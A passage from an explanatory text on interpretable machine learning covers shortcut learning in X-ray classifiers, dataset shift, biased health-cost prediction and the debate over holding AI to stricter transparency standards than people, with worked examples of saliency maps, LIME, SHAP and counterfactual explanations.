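The researchers then varied the gap in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, training on 10,000 patients from each. When 5 percent had pneumonia at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Still, someone choosing between these two networks by their scores on the familiar hospitals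 would probably have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources to get the right answer. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Its predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though those positive and negative training images came from the same region.

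DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To check, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This moved the output towards the diagnosis that went with the new marker, and moved it more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The swap is better evidence than the maps because it shows that changing the marker changes the output.

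Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", models that each look for a particular giveaway, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but a detective can only detect the kind of shortcut it was built to find.

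These X-ray networks are old, and it is unclear how common such failures are today. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that machine learning is "rife" with models that do very well in training and fail in real settings, but they give no figures. Good figures would be hard to get, since a survey can count only the failures that somebody noticed. Some systems do well in use, as the Swedish screening trial showed.

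### When the cases change

A system that relies on nothing improper can also become less accurate in a new setting. If the system from the start of this section moves to a heart clinic where half the patients have pacemakers, its accuracy drops from 90 percent to about 76 percent, even though its parameters are the same.

Sometimes the accuracy stays the same and the system becomes nearly useless anyway. Suppose it detects 90 percent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 percent of everyone else. These are its alarms for 1,000 patients at two hospitals:

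| | 340 patients have pneumonia | 10 patients have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 306 | 9 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Doctors at the second hospital would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Counting how many turned out to be right would reveal the problem within weeks, but explaining each alarm would not show how rare the disease is among the hospital's patients.

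The same thing can happen at one hospital over time, such as when it buys new scanners or starts to admit different patients. A test from before the change is then in effect a test on another hospital's patients. Staff can keep comparing outputs with outcomes, but this is slow for a disease that takes two years to appear. In the meantime, they can at least check whether new scans still look like those in the test.

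### Predicting the wrong thing

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The paper estimated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

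More accurate predictions would not have helped. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one receives $9,000 worth of care a year and the other only $5,000 because she cannot get time off work for appointments. A model that predicts both figures exactly gets a perfect score but ranks the second person lower on the list for help. Looking inside the model might show only a sensible way of predicting costs.

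Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. This test uses a different outcome from the one the developers chose, so somebody has to doubt the label before thinking to run it. Huang and Grote give other examples, such as predicting a student's grades from the school's past results, or predicting whether defendants will reoffend from their criminal history, which counts against people from heavily policed communities. The asthma model arguably belongs with these rather than with the shortcuts, because its label recorded whether patients died after receiving the usual care.

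### Would an explanation have revealed the fault?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. But before they made their heat maps, the Spanish test had shown that something was wrong, and Zech and colleagues had reported that networks could pick up on markers. Engineers often have no such test result or earlier report to guide them.

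Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They deliberately built faulty networks, including one that sorted X-rays of hands into age groups. In its training images, they had pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue instead. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the group paired with that cue more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

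They then tried three kinds of post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model: heat maps, scores for concepts that the user names in advance, and lists of the training images that most influenced an output. When an X-ray had the tag on it, heat maps of a faulty network highlighted the tag, but heat maps of a sound network that did not use it tended to highlight it too. Heat maps and concept scores both worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

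An engineer who does not suspect the tag may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations would not alert her. Their figures are slightly more favorable to heat maps, because for three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar. But to see that difference, she would need a sound copy of her network, which she does not have.

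The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned of possible giveaways and others were not. These were the median answers for faulty models:

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
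| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning somewhat more hesitant, but did not get them to reject the model. The lists of training images may just have made people warier in general, since participants who saw the lists also gave sound models a 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, offers a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unsuspected shortcuts. According to its subtitle, some may be effective. Both papers could be right, because a shortcut may leave a trace in the explanations that a statistical method can measure but a busy engineer would miss.

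### What more testing would find

Huang and Grote report a more modest view of explanations, which they attribute to Freiesleben and Grote (2023) and Baron (2025). On this view, explanations are best understood as a sanity check, and other remedies are more efficient, such as preparing the data better or using software that flags cases unlike those in training. Tests at new sites, separate results for subgroups and monitoring after deployment fit this view.

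The X-ray studies mostly support relying on tests rather than explanations. The tests in Indiana and Spain showed that something was wrong without anyone looking inside a network. A hospital that gets such a result can decline to buy the system without learning about metal tokens, but the developers who have to repair it need to find the cause.

But testing at a new hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition therefore show the tube, and a network may learn to detect tubes. It could do well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss patients in the emergency department who do not have a tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction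 of the X-ray at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. So shortcuts may also have contributed to the half of its performance that their detector kept.

Once somebody suspects that the model relies on the tube, they can easily test this with X-rays of untreated patients. A heat map that lights up around the tube might prompt that suspicion. It is therefore worth looking at a few heat maps, which take little effort, but a normal-looking one doesn't show that the model is sound. More testing has a similar weakness. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence from tests is sufficient, and sufficiently diverse, to trust a model. They also note that several explanation methods can agree and all be wrong.

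Testing is therefore the right tool for finding weak subgroups, shortcuts that work only at some hospitals, and the effects of changes in the mix of patients, provided that testers can get the relevant cases and the right answers for them. Looking inside the model is most useful when every available test set has the same flaw, as with the chest tubes and the asthma patients, and a model that people can read directly is better for this than a heat map. In the asthma and health cost cases, though, people also had to know how the records came about. A doctor who knew that asthma patients went straight to intensive care could have warned the team before they trained a model.

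## Do we ask more of machines than of people?

If a bank doesn't use an opaque system, a person usually decides instead, and nobody can directly inspect her reasoning either. A loan officer may say she refused an applicant because his income was too low, but nobody checks this against what happened in her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI often apply a double standard.

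In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. It also wanted regulators in fields such as law, medicine and finance to be able to require more transparent systems even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that the people who now make decisions in these fields can't meet that standard. Huang and Grote report that some critics of a right to explanation still object that it would demand more than public policy, or even the best scientific practice, now provides.

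Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think people often ask for the wrong kind. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a physicist could describe the molecules in her body, and a biologist could describe how the parts of her brain work together. Her friends would say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. It doesn't mention neurons, and it is the only one of the three that her friends can use. Zerilli and colleagues want something similar for algorithms, such as telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had driven less at night.

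Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them than from people. The psychological evidence is relevant mainly to the first premise.

### People are often wrong about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson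 concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about why people do such things, rather than by observing the cause. Outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave.

The stocking experiment shows less than it seems to. Researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, and each shopper knew only her own choice. The last pair's position may also have made it feel softest to her, in which case the reason she gave was incomplete rather than false.

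Choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated in 2005, is harder to dismiss. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes the experiment. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

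In later experiments, when participants chose again between the same faces after the switch, they kept selecting the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues tried a similar trick with political opinions. They asked people to rate a policy statement, then told some of them that their positive rating was for the opposite claim. Many did not notice and gave reasons for an opinion they had not expressed. The change in opinion was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

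These experiments show that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them. The choices also mattered little to the participants, whereas a surgeon who has spent a week deciding whether to operate probably has more to report. Still, experience does not make people immune to bias. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity about a case affects judges and jurors in similar ways, although most of them try their best to be impartial.

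So a person's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused her decision. This doesn't show that people and AI systems are equally opaque. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human reasons and AI explanations predict later decisions. Software's explanations of a model can also be wrong, as can a language model's account of its own answer.

### What happens after someone gives a reason

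Peters's main reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that giving a reason commits a person to it. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him because he lacked relevant experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will probably call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start to decide based on experience, even if something else caused the first rejection. The choice-blindness follow-ups support this, because people later acted on reasons they had made up.

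Explaining a model with a separate program does not make the model follow the explanation. Peters imagines a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, and the model relies on ethnicity, but the explanation program gives age as the reason. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who gave age as her reason might at least start basing her decisions on age.

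The effect is plausible but may be weak. Peters infers that people mostly live up to the reasons they give, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a rejected applicant sees only his own case, so a recruiter could be inconsistent for years without anyone noticing. Her commitment to her stated reasons also can't help him, because it affects only her later decisions. And the reply does not apply to a readable model like the nurses' card, because the stated rule produces every decision.

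People can also question a recruiter. If the applicant points out that the recruiter overlooked two years at another firm, the recruiter may change her mind or think of a better excuse for her decision. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that giving reasons in this sense requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. It warns that people who mistake the output of explanation software for reasons may come to rely too much on the AI system.

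Auditors can test a model in ways that they can't test a recruiter. They can run 10,000 applications through it, change only the applicant's sex, run them again and count how many decisions change. A recruiter would get tired, recognise the applications or guess what the test was for. However, an applicant could telephone a recruiter to ask about a decision, while he benefits from a test of the model only if someone with access runs it.

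### Familiar mistakes and strange ones

Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. His most dramatic example is the fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. He also worries that while people "will continue to be racist in predictable ways", AI systems may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide it.

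*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that people know many of the social norms that shape human decisions, so they can often work out why someone made a decision even if that person can't explain it. A hospital knows that tired doctors miss things, and can limit their hours without studying their brains. It would have had no similar reason to expect a COVID-19 detector to respond to the left-right markers on an X-ray, because radiologists do not make that mistake.

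Hill gives no evidence of how predictable human mistakes are, and the shoppers did not predict their own. But once psychologists had found the effect of position, anyone designing a ballot paper could allow for it by varying the order of the names. People could learn about a model's mistakes in the same way if it stayed unchanged for years, but they lose much of that knowledge whenever the developer replaces the model. Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between AI systems and people if the systems were as slow to change and as predictable, so his argument is more about unfamiliar decision-makers than about machines.

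### When one model decides for everyone

The mistakes of many people are also less likely to coincide. Suppose each of five loan officers, working for different banks, has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If all five banks use the same model, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10 percent. Loan officers share prejudices, so the true figure for people would be well above 1 in 100,000, but she would usually have a better chance of finding one who accepts her.

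Zerilli and colleagues do not think that the scale of a machine's decisions justifies holding it to a stricter standard than people. Some people's decisions also have wide effects. A supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and a leader who can send soldiers to war affects far more people than a loan officer does. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for more transparency from both people and machines when more is at stake. Their position avoids unfairness to machines but gives their critics much of what they want, because a model that decides for millions of people would have to meet the standard for a supreme court.

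Scale is mainly a reason for careful testing, and perhaps for banks not to share a model. It also makes explanations more valuable to the applicant, who can't get a second opinion from another bank that uses the same model. But engineers who find a fault can correct it for every future applicant at once, which nobody can do with 500 loan officers.

### Why courts ask for reasons

Public institutions ask officials for reasons partly because they do not fully trust them. Judges write down their reasoning so that a higher court can review it, and committee members have to defend their views to one another. Critics of opaque AI can argue that AI should be compared with these procedures, not with one person's introspection.

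Zerilli and colleagues think these safeguards are weaker than they look. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and many appeals need permission. People in groups may be swayed by a justification even if it is a bad one. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. Those who added "because I have to make copies" succeeded more often than those who gave no reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a photocopier queue differs from a public committee.

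Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, draw a different lesson from the courts. Suppose a trial judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in a water pollution law includes wetlands. She may privately want to protect wetlands, but an appeal court assesses only whether her arguments are good. In philosophers' terms, it examines her normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision, and not her motivating reasons, which led her to make it. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by AI decisions need this kind of justification, not an explanation of what happened inside the model.

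This supports equal treatment, but there are exceptions. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal court would care about a bribe, and motives matter in much the same way when someone suspects discrimination. The comparison also has a limit, because an appeal court can overturn the judge's decision if her arguments fail, while a bank that gives a poor justification for a model's refusal can write a better one without changing the refusal. Someone would have to check that the model's decisions fit the justification, for example by changing the facts cited in the justification and running the model again.

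### Should designers have to look inside?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They start from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be. Engineers can often find out more about an algorithm's design than anyone can about a brain's, and can change it more easily. They are also responsible for that design in a way that nobody is responsible for the wiring of another person's brain.

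Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. In the language of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. That description is true, but it omits the problem engineers need to fix, which is that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

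The example shows that investigators need details of the design after a failure. But engineers wrote the rules for that stability system and could read them, while they often can't make sense of a trained network.

Günther and Kasirzadeh turn this difficulty into a second argument. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures partly by calculating a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

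where each x is the colour of one dot. No belief about dogs corresponds to this number, so nobody can explain the network's answer in terms of beliefs. They conclude that people have no choice but to use explanations of the design. But someone who can't understand the number won't learn much from being told that the network calculates it. People can't say how they recognise a dog either, so the example shows less of a contrast than Günther and Kasirzadeh need. Their case is stronger for loans and parole, where officials can usually name legitimate grounds for a decision and the public can ask whether the model relies on them.

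They also mention, but don't develop, the point that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. An employer who scanned a recruiter's brain to check her reasons would wrong her even if the scan worked. Inspecting a model does not wrong the model, though its owner may object.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). That is probably part of the explanation, although familiarity with human mistakes is a better reason to treat the two differently.

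*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Non-experts valued AI systems whose decisions people can understand, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, even in those cases.

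People may answer differently when they have time to discuss a particular use. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two UK citizens' juries of 18 people, each lasting five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted on which they preferred in two healthcare and two other scenarios. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, much as London argues for medicine. In the other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because they thought explanations help individuals and society to learn and do better in future.

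Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country's views, but they had far longer to consider the question than most survey respondents. Both studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, so attitudes may have changed since. Participants in both were also told that more of one quality meant less of the other, which is often not true of real systems.

### A bank with one model

Suppose a bank replaces 200 loan officers with one opaque model. The bank never fully knew how the officers reached their decisions, so it would be unfair to reject the model only because its decisions can't be fully explained either. Whether officers or a model decide, the bank should be able to say which grounds for refusal are legitimate and show, as far as anyone can measure this, how often it refuses people who would have repaid.

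But some of what the bank could once leave to the officers now takes deliberate work. An applicant could argue with an officer, so the bank needs someone who can hear the argument and overrule the model. Two hundred officers would not all have made the same mistake, so the bank has to look harder for mistakes that the model repeats. The reasons given to applicants do not bind the model, so the bank has to check that they match what the model did.

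## How do after-the-fact explanation methods work?

A bank that uses an opaque model usually needs a post-hoc explanation to check whether the reasons it gives applicants match what the model did. Most popular methods for producing these explanations belong to four families. The families compute different things and can give very different results for the same decision. This is easiest to see with a model small enough to check by hand.

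Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year, has been in her job for four years and owes £9,000. The bank's model calculates

score = income in thousands of pounds + 2 × years in job − 10 if debts are above £8,000

and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 35. She scores 30 + 8 − 10, or 28. Nobody needs an explanation method for a formula this short. But the methods work in much the same way on a network with a billion parameters, and here anyone can compare their results with the actual rule.

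### Gradients and heat maps

The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Training also uses gradients, but to find out how to change the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed.

The woman's gradient is 1 point per £1,000 of income, 2 points per year in her job, and 0 for debts, because owing £9,001 or £8,999 would make no difference to her score. Paying off £1,000 would raise her score by ten points and get her the loan, but a gradient covers only tiny changes, so the zero doesn't mean that her debts don't matter. The other two figures depend on the units used, so they don't show that years matter more than income. If the bank counted months instead of years, the 2 would become 0.17.

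The dots of a photograph all use the same scale of brightness, so people can compare their gradients directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make saliency maps, a kind of heat map. For an image I₀ and the network's score S for a class such as "dog", they calculate

w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

which is one number for each dot of a grey picture. (For colour pictures they take the largest of a dot's three values.) They then ignore the minus signs and display the sizes as a second picture. The photograph of Anna, with its 10,000 dots, would give a map of 10,000 gradients. A bright spot marks a place where a small change in brightness would change the score a lot. It doesn't show whether the score would go up or down, or what it is about that place that matters.

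Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright areas to coincide with the object, and used boxes based on their maps to enter a competition for locating objects in photographs. Even with five guesses per image, they had an error rate of 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner. This is a respectable result, because their network was trained only on labels for whole images, not on the objects' locations. It suggests that the maps often highlight the dog, but it doesn't show why the network's score for "dog" is high.

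Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses the grids of numbers that an image network calculates partway through processing a picture. Each grid shows roughly how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid, adds the grids together using these averages as weights, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse patch of colour over the areas that raised the score.

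A gradient is among the fastest explanations to compute, since one backward pass through the network gives all the values for an image. But the program needs access to the parameters, and the score has to change smoothly with the input. A model made entirely of yes-or-no questions, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a variant called integrated gradients, which covers larger changes. The user picks a comparison case x′, and the share of input i is

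(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x

Suppose we compare the woman with someone who earns £36,000, has been in the job for five years and owes £5,000. That person scores 46, which is 18 more than she does. Her income accounts for −6 of the difference, her years in the job for −2 and her debts for 0. The other ten points are missing because the score drops suddenly at £8,000 of debt, and a sudden drop has no slope. Most neural networks have no such jumps, so their shares add up to the whole difference.

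### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, doesn't need the parameters. The program makes altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the big model's outputs. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

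Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the bank's model, x is the real application, z is an altered copy of it, and D is the distance between the two. The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many inputs g may use.

These are five copies of the woman's application that differ only in her debts, with σ set at £2,000:

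| Debts | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| £7,000 | 38 | 0.37 |
| £8,000 | 38 | 0.78 |
| £9,000 | 28 | 1.00 |
| £10,000 | 28 | 0.78 |
| £11,000 | 28 | 0.37 |

The straight line that best fits this data falls by about 3.4 points for every £1,000 of debt. A real run would use thousands of copies and vary all three inputs at once, but it would give the same kind of output, a short list of inputs with a weight for each.

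The 3.4 depends heavily on which copies the program makes. If all their debts are within £500 of £9,000, the line is flat, like the gradient. If their debts are spread evenly from £1,000 to £17,000 and all the copies count equally, the line falls by about 0.9 points per £1,000. None of these lines describes the rule, because a straight line can't represent a sudden drop. LIME assumes that the model is close to a straight line near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues say that when this assumption is false, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, but that the program can measure how badly the line fits and report this to the user.

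The program makes copies of a text with words deleted, or of an image with patches greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME's list for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The list was useful because the clue the model used was a word. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, greying out patches won't reveal that.

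LIME takes more computation than a gradient because it has to run the model on every copy. With 5,000 copies on a 2016 laptop, explaining one output took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one image took about ten minutes with the network tested. Both would be faster today.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between a case's score and the average score among the inputs. They took the method of division from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to share the proceeds of a joint project fairly. Imagine that the inputs become known one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in the expected score when it becomes known, and since this may depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

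φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The value function v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists the four conditions that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never changes v gets nothing. If the scores of two models are added together, so are the shares. Shapley proved that no other formula meets all four conditions. But his proof takes v as given, and most arguments about SHAP are about how to define v.

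For the refused loan, suppose that past applicants earned £36,000 on average and had been in their jobs for five years on average, that three in ten owed more than £8,000, and that these facts were unrelated. Their average score is 36 + 10 − 3, or 43, and the woman's is 15 points lower. SHAP gives −6 to her income, −2 to her years in the job and −7 to her debts. Debts now have the largest share, although their gradient was zero, because SHAP compares her with other applicants, while the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to her own figures. The shares also depend on which applicants she is compared with. At another bank that used the same model but whose applicants earned £25,000 on average, her income would get +5.

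### Two versions of SHAP

When the inputs are related, the program needs a rule for filling in the ones that are not yet known. In an even simpler model, the score equals income, recorded as 1 for high and 0 for low. The bank also records postcode as 1 or 0, but the model ignores it. Half the applicants have a high income, and postcode always matches income. One applicant has a 1 for both.

The conditional version, also called observational, averages only over applicants who share the known values:

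v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional version, also called marginal, keeps the known values and draws the rest from all applicants, whether or not they go together:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

This gives the following expected scores:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Income and postcode can come in only two orders. In the conditional version, whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds 0, so each gets a share of 0.25. In the interventional version, income adds 0.5 in either order and postcode adds nothing, so their shares are 0.5 and 0. An applicant with a 0 for both gets the same figures with minus signs.

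Both calculations are correct. The interventional one measures how the score depends on the model's inputs, and changing the postcode does not affect it. The conditional one measures how much each fact helps an observer predict the score, and an applicant's postcode alone is enough to predict it perfectly. If critics accused the bank of refusing people because of where they live, the bank could cite the interventional value of 0, while the critics could cite the conditional value of 0.25.

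Janzing and colleagues, who use a version of this example, think the conditional method is wrong for explaining a model because it gives credit to an input that the model ignores. They point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which was easier to compute. On this view, the approximation was better than the definition, and researchers who changed it to match the definition more closely made it worse.

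But to fill in the table, the interventional version had to run the model on an applicant with a low income and a postcode of 1, and no such applicant exists. This does no harm when the model ignores postcode, but a trained network may give almost any output for a combination of inputs that wasn't in its training data. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for the conditional version, warns that the results can be misleading when inputs are strongly related. The conditional version avoids impossible applicants but needs a good estimate of how the inputs are related, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found it highly sensitive to sparse data.

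Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict who would fail to repay. They then ranked each applicant's inputs by one version or the other and set the top ten to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in this type of model an input's interventional value is exactly the change in the prediction that setting the input to its average would undo. The inputs also included age, which applicants can't change. Still, the test shows which version suits someone who wants to know what the model responds to.

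In their other test, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A biologist doesn't much care which of two closely related genes the model used, so sharing the credit between them makes sense. Neither version accounts for how some inputs cause others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that does, but its users have to know those causes. For example, it can allow for the fact that people with higher incomes can move to more expensive areas.

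Researchers have not settled on which version of SHAP values to use. Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both. A bank that provides SHAP values should therefore state which version it used.

SHAP can also take a lot of computation. With M inputs there are 2ᴹ sets to evaluate, which is 8 for the refused loan but about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30, so programs usually evaluate only a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights the copies in a particular way, which makes the sampling more efficient. The conditional version takes even more computation because the program has to estimate the missing inputs for every set, sometimes by training a separate model for each.

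### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that gets the wanted score y′ and is as close as possible to the real input x. It minimises

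λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the penalty for missing the wanted score, and d is the distance between the two inputs. Any score of at least 35 will do for a loan, so the bank would penalize only a shortfall. The program raises λ until the score is close enough. The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the input, not the parameters. It can get stuck on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

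The refused woman could reach 35 in three ways, and which is nearest depends on the measure of distance. The last column below assumes that the typical spread among applicants is £10,000 for income, £4,000 for debts and four years for time in the job:

| Change | Distance in raw numbers | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £7,000 more | 7,000 | 0.70 |
| Owe £1,000 less | 1,000 | 0.25 |
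| Stay in the job 3.5 years longer | 3.5 | 0.88 |

Using raw numbers, the program would recommend waiting three and a half years, because the bank records time in years and money in pounds. Dividing by the spread gives the more sensible answer of paying off £1,000. A gradient-based search could easily miss it, since the gradient for debts is zero. With only three inputs, though, a program can try many values instead.

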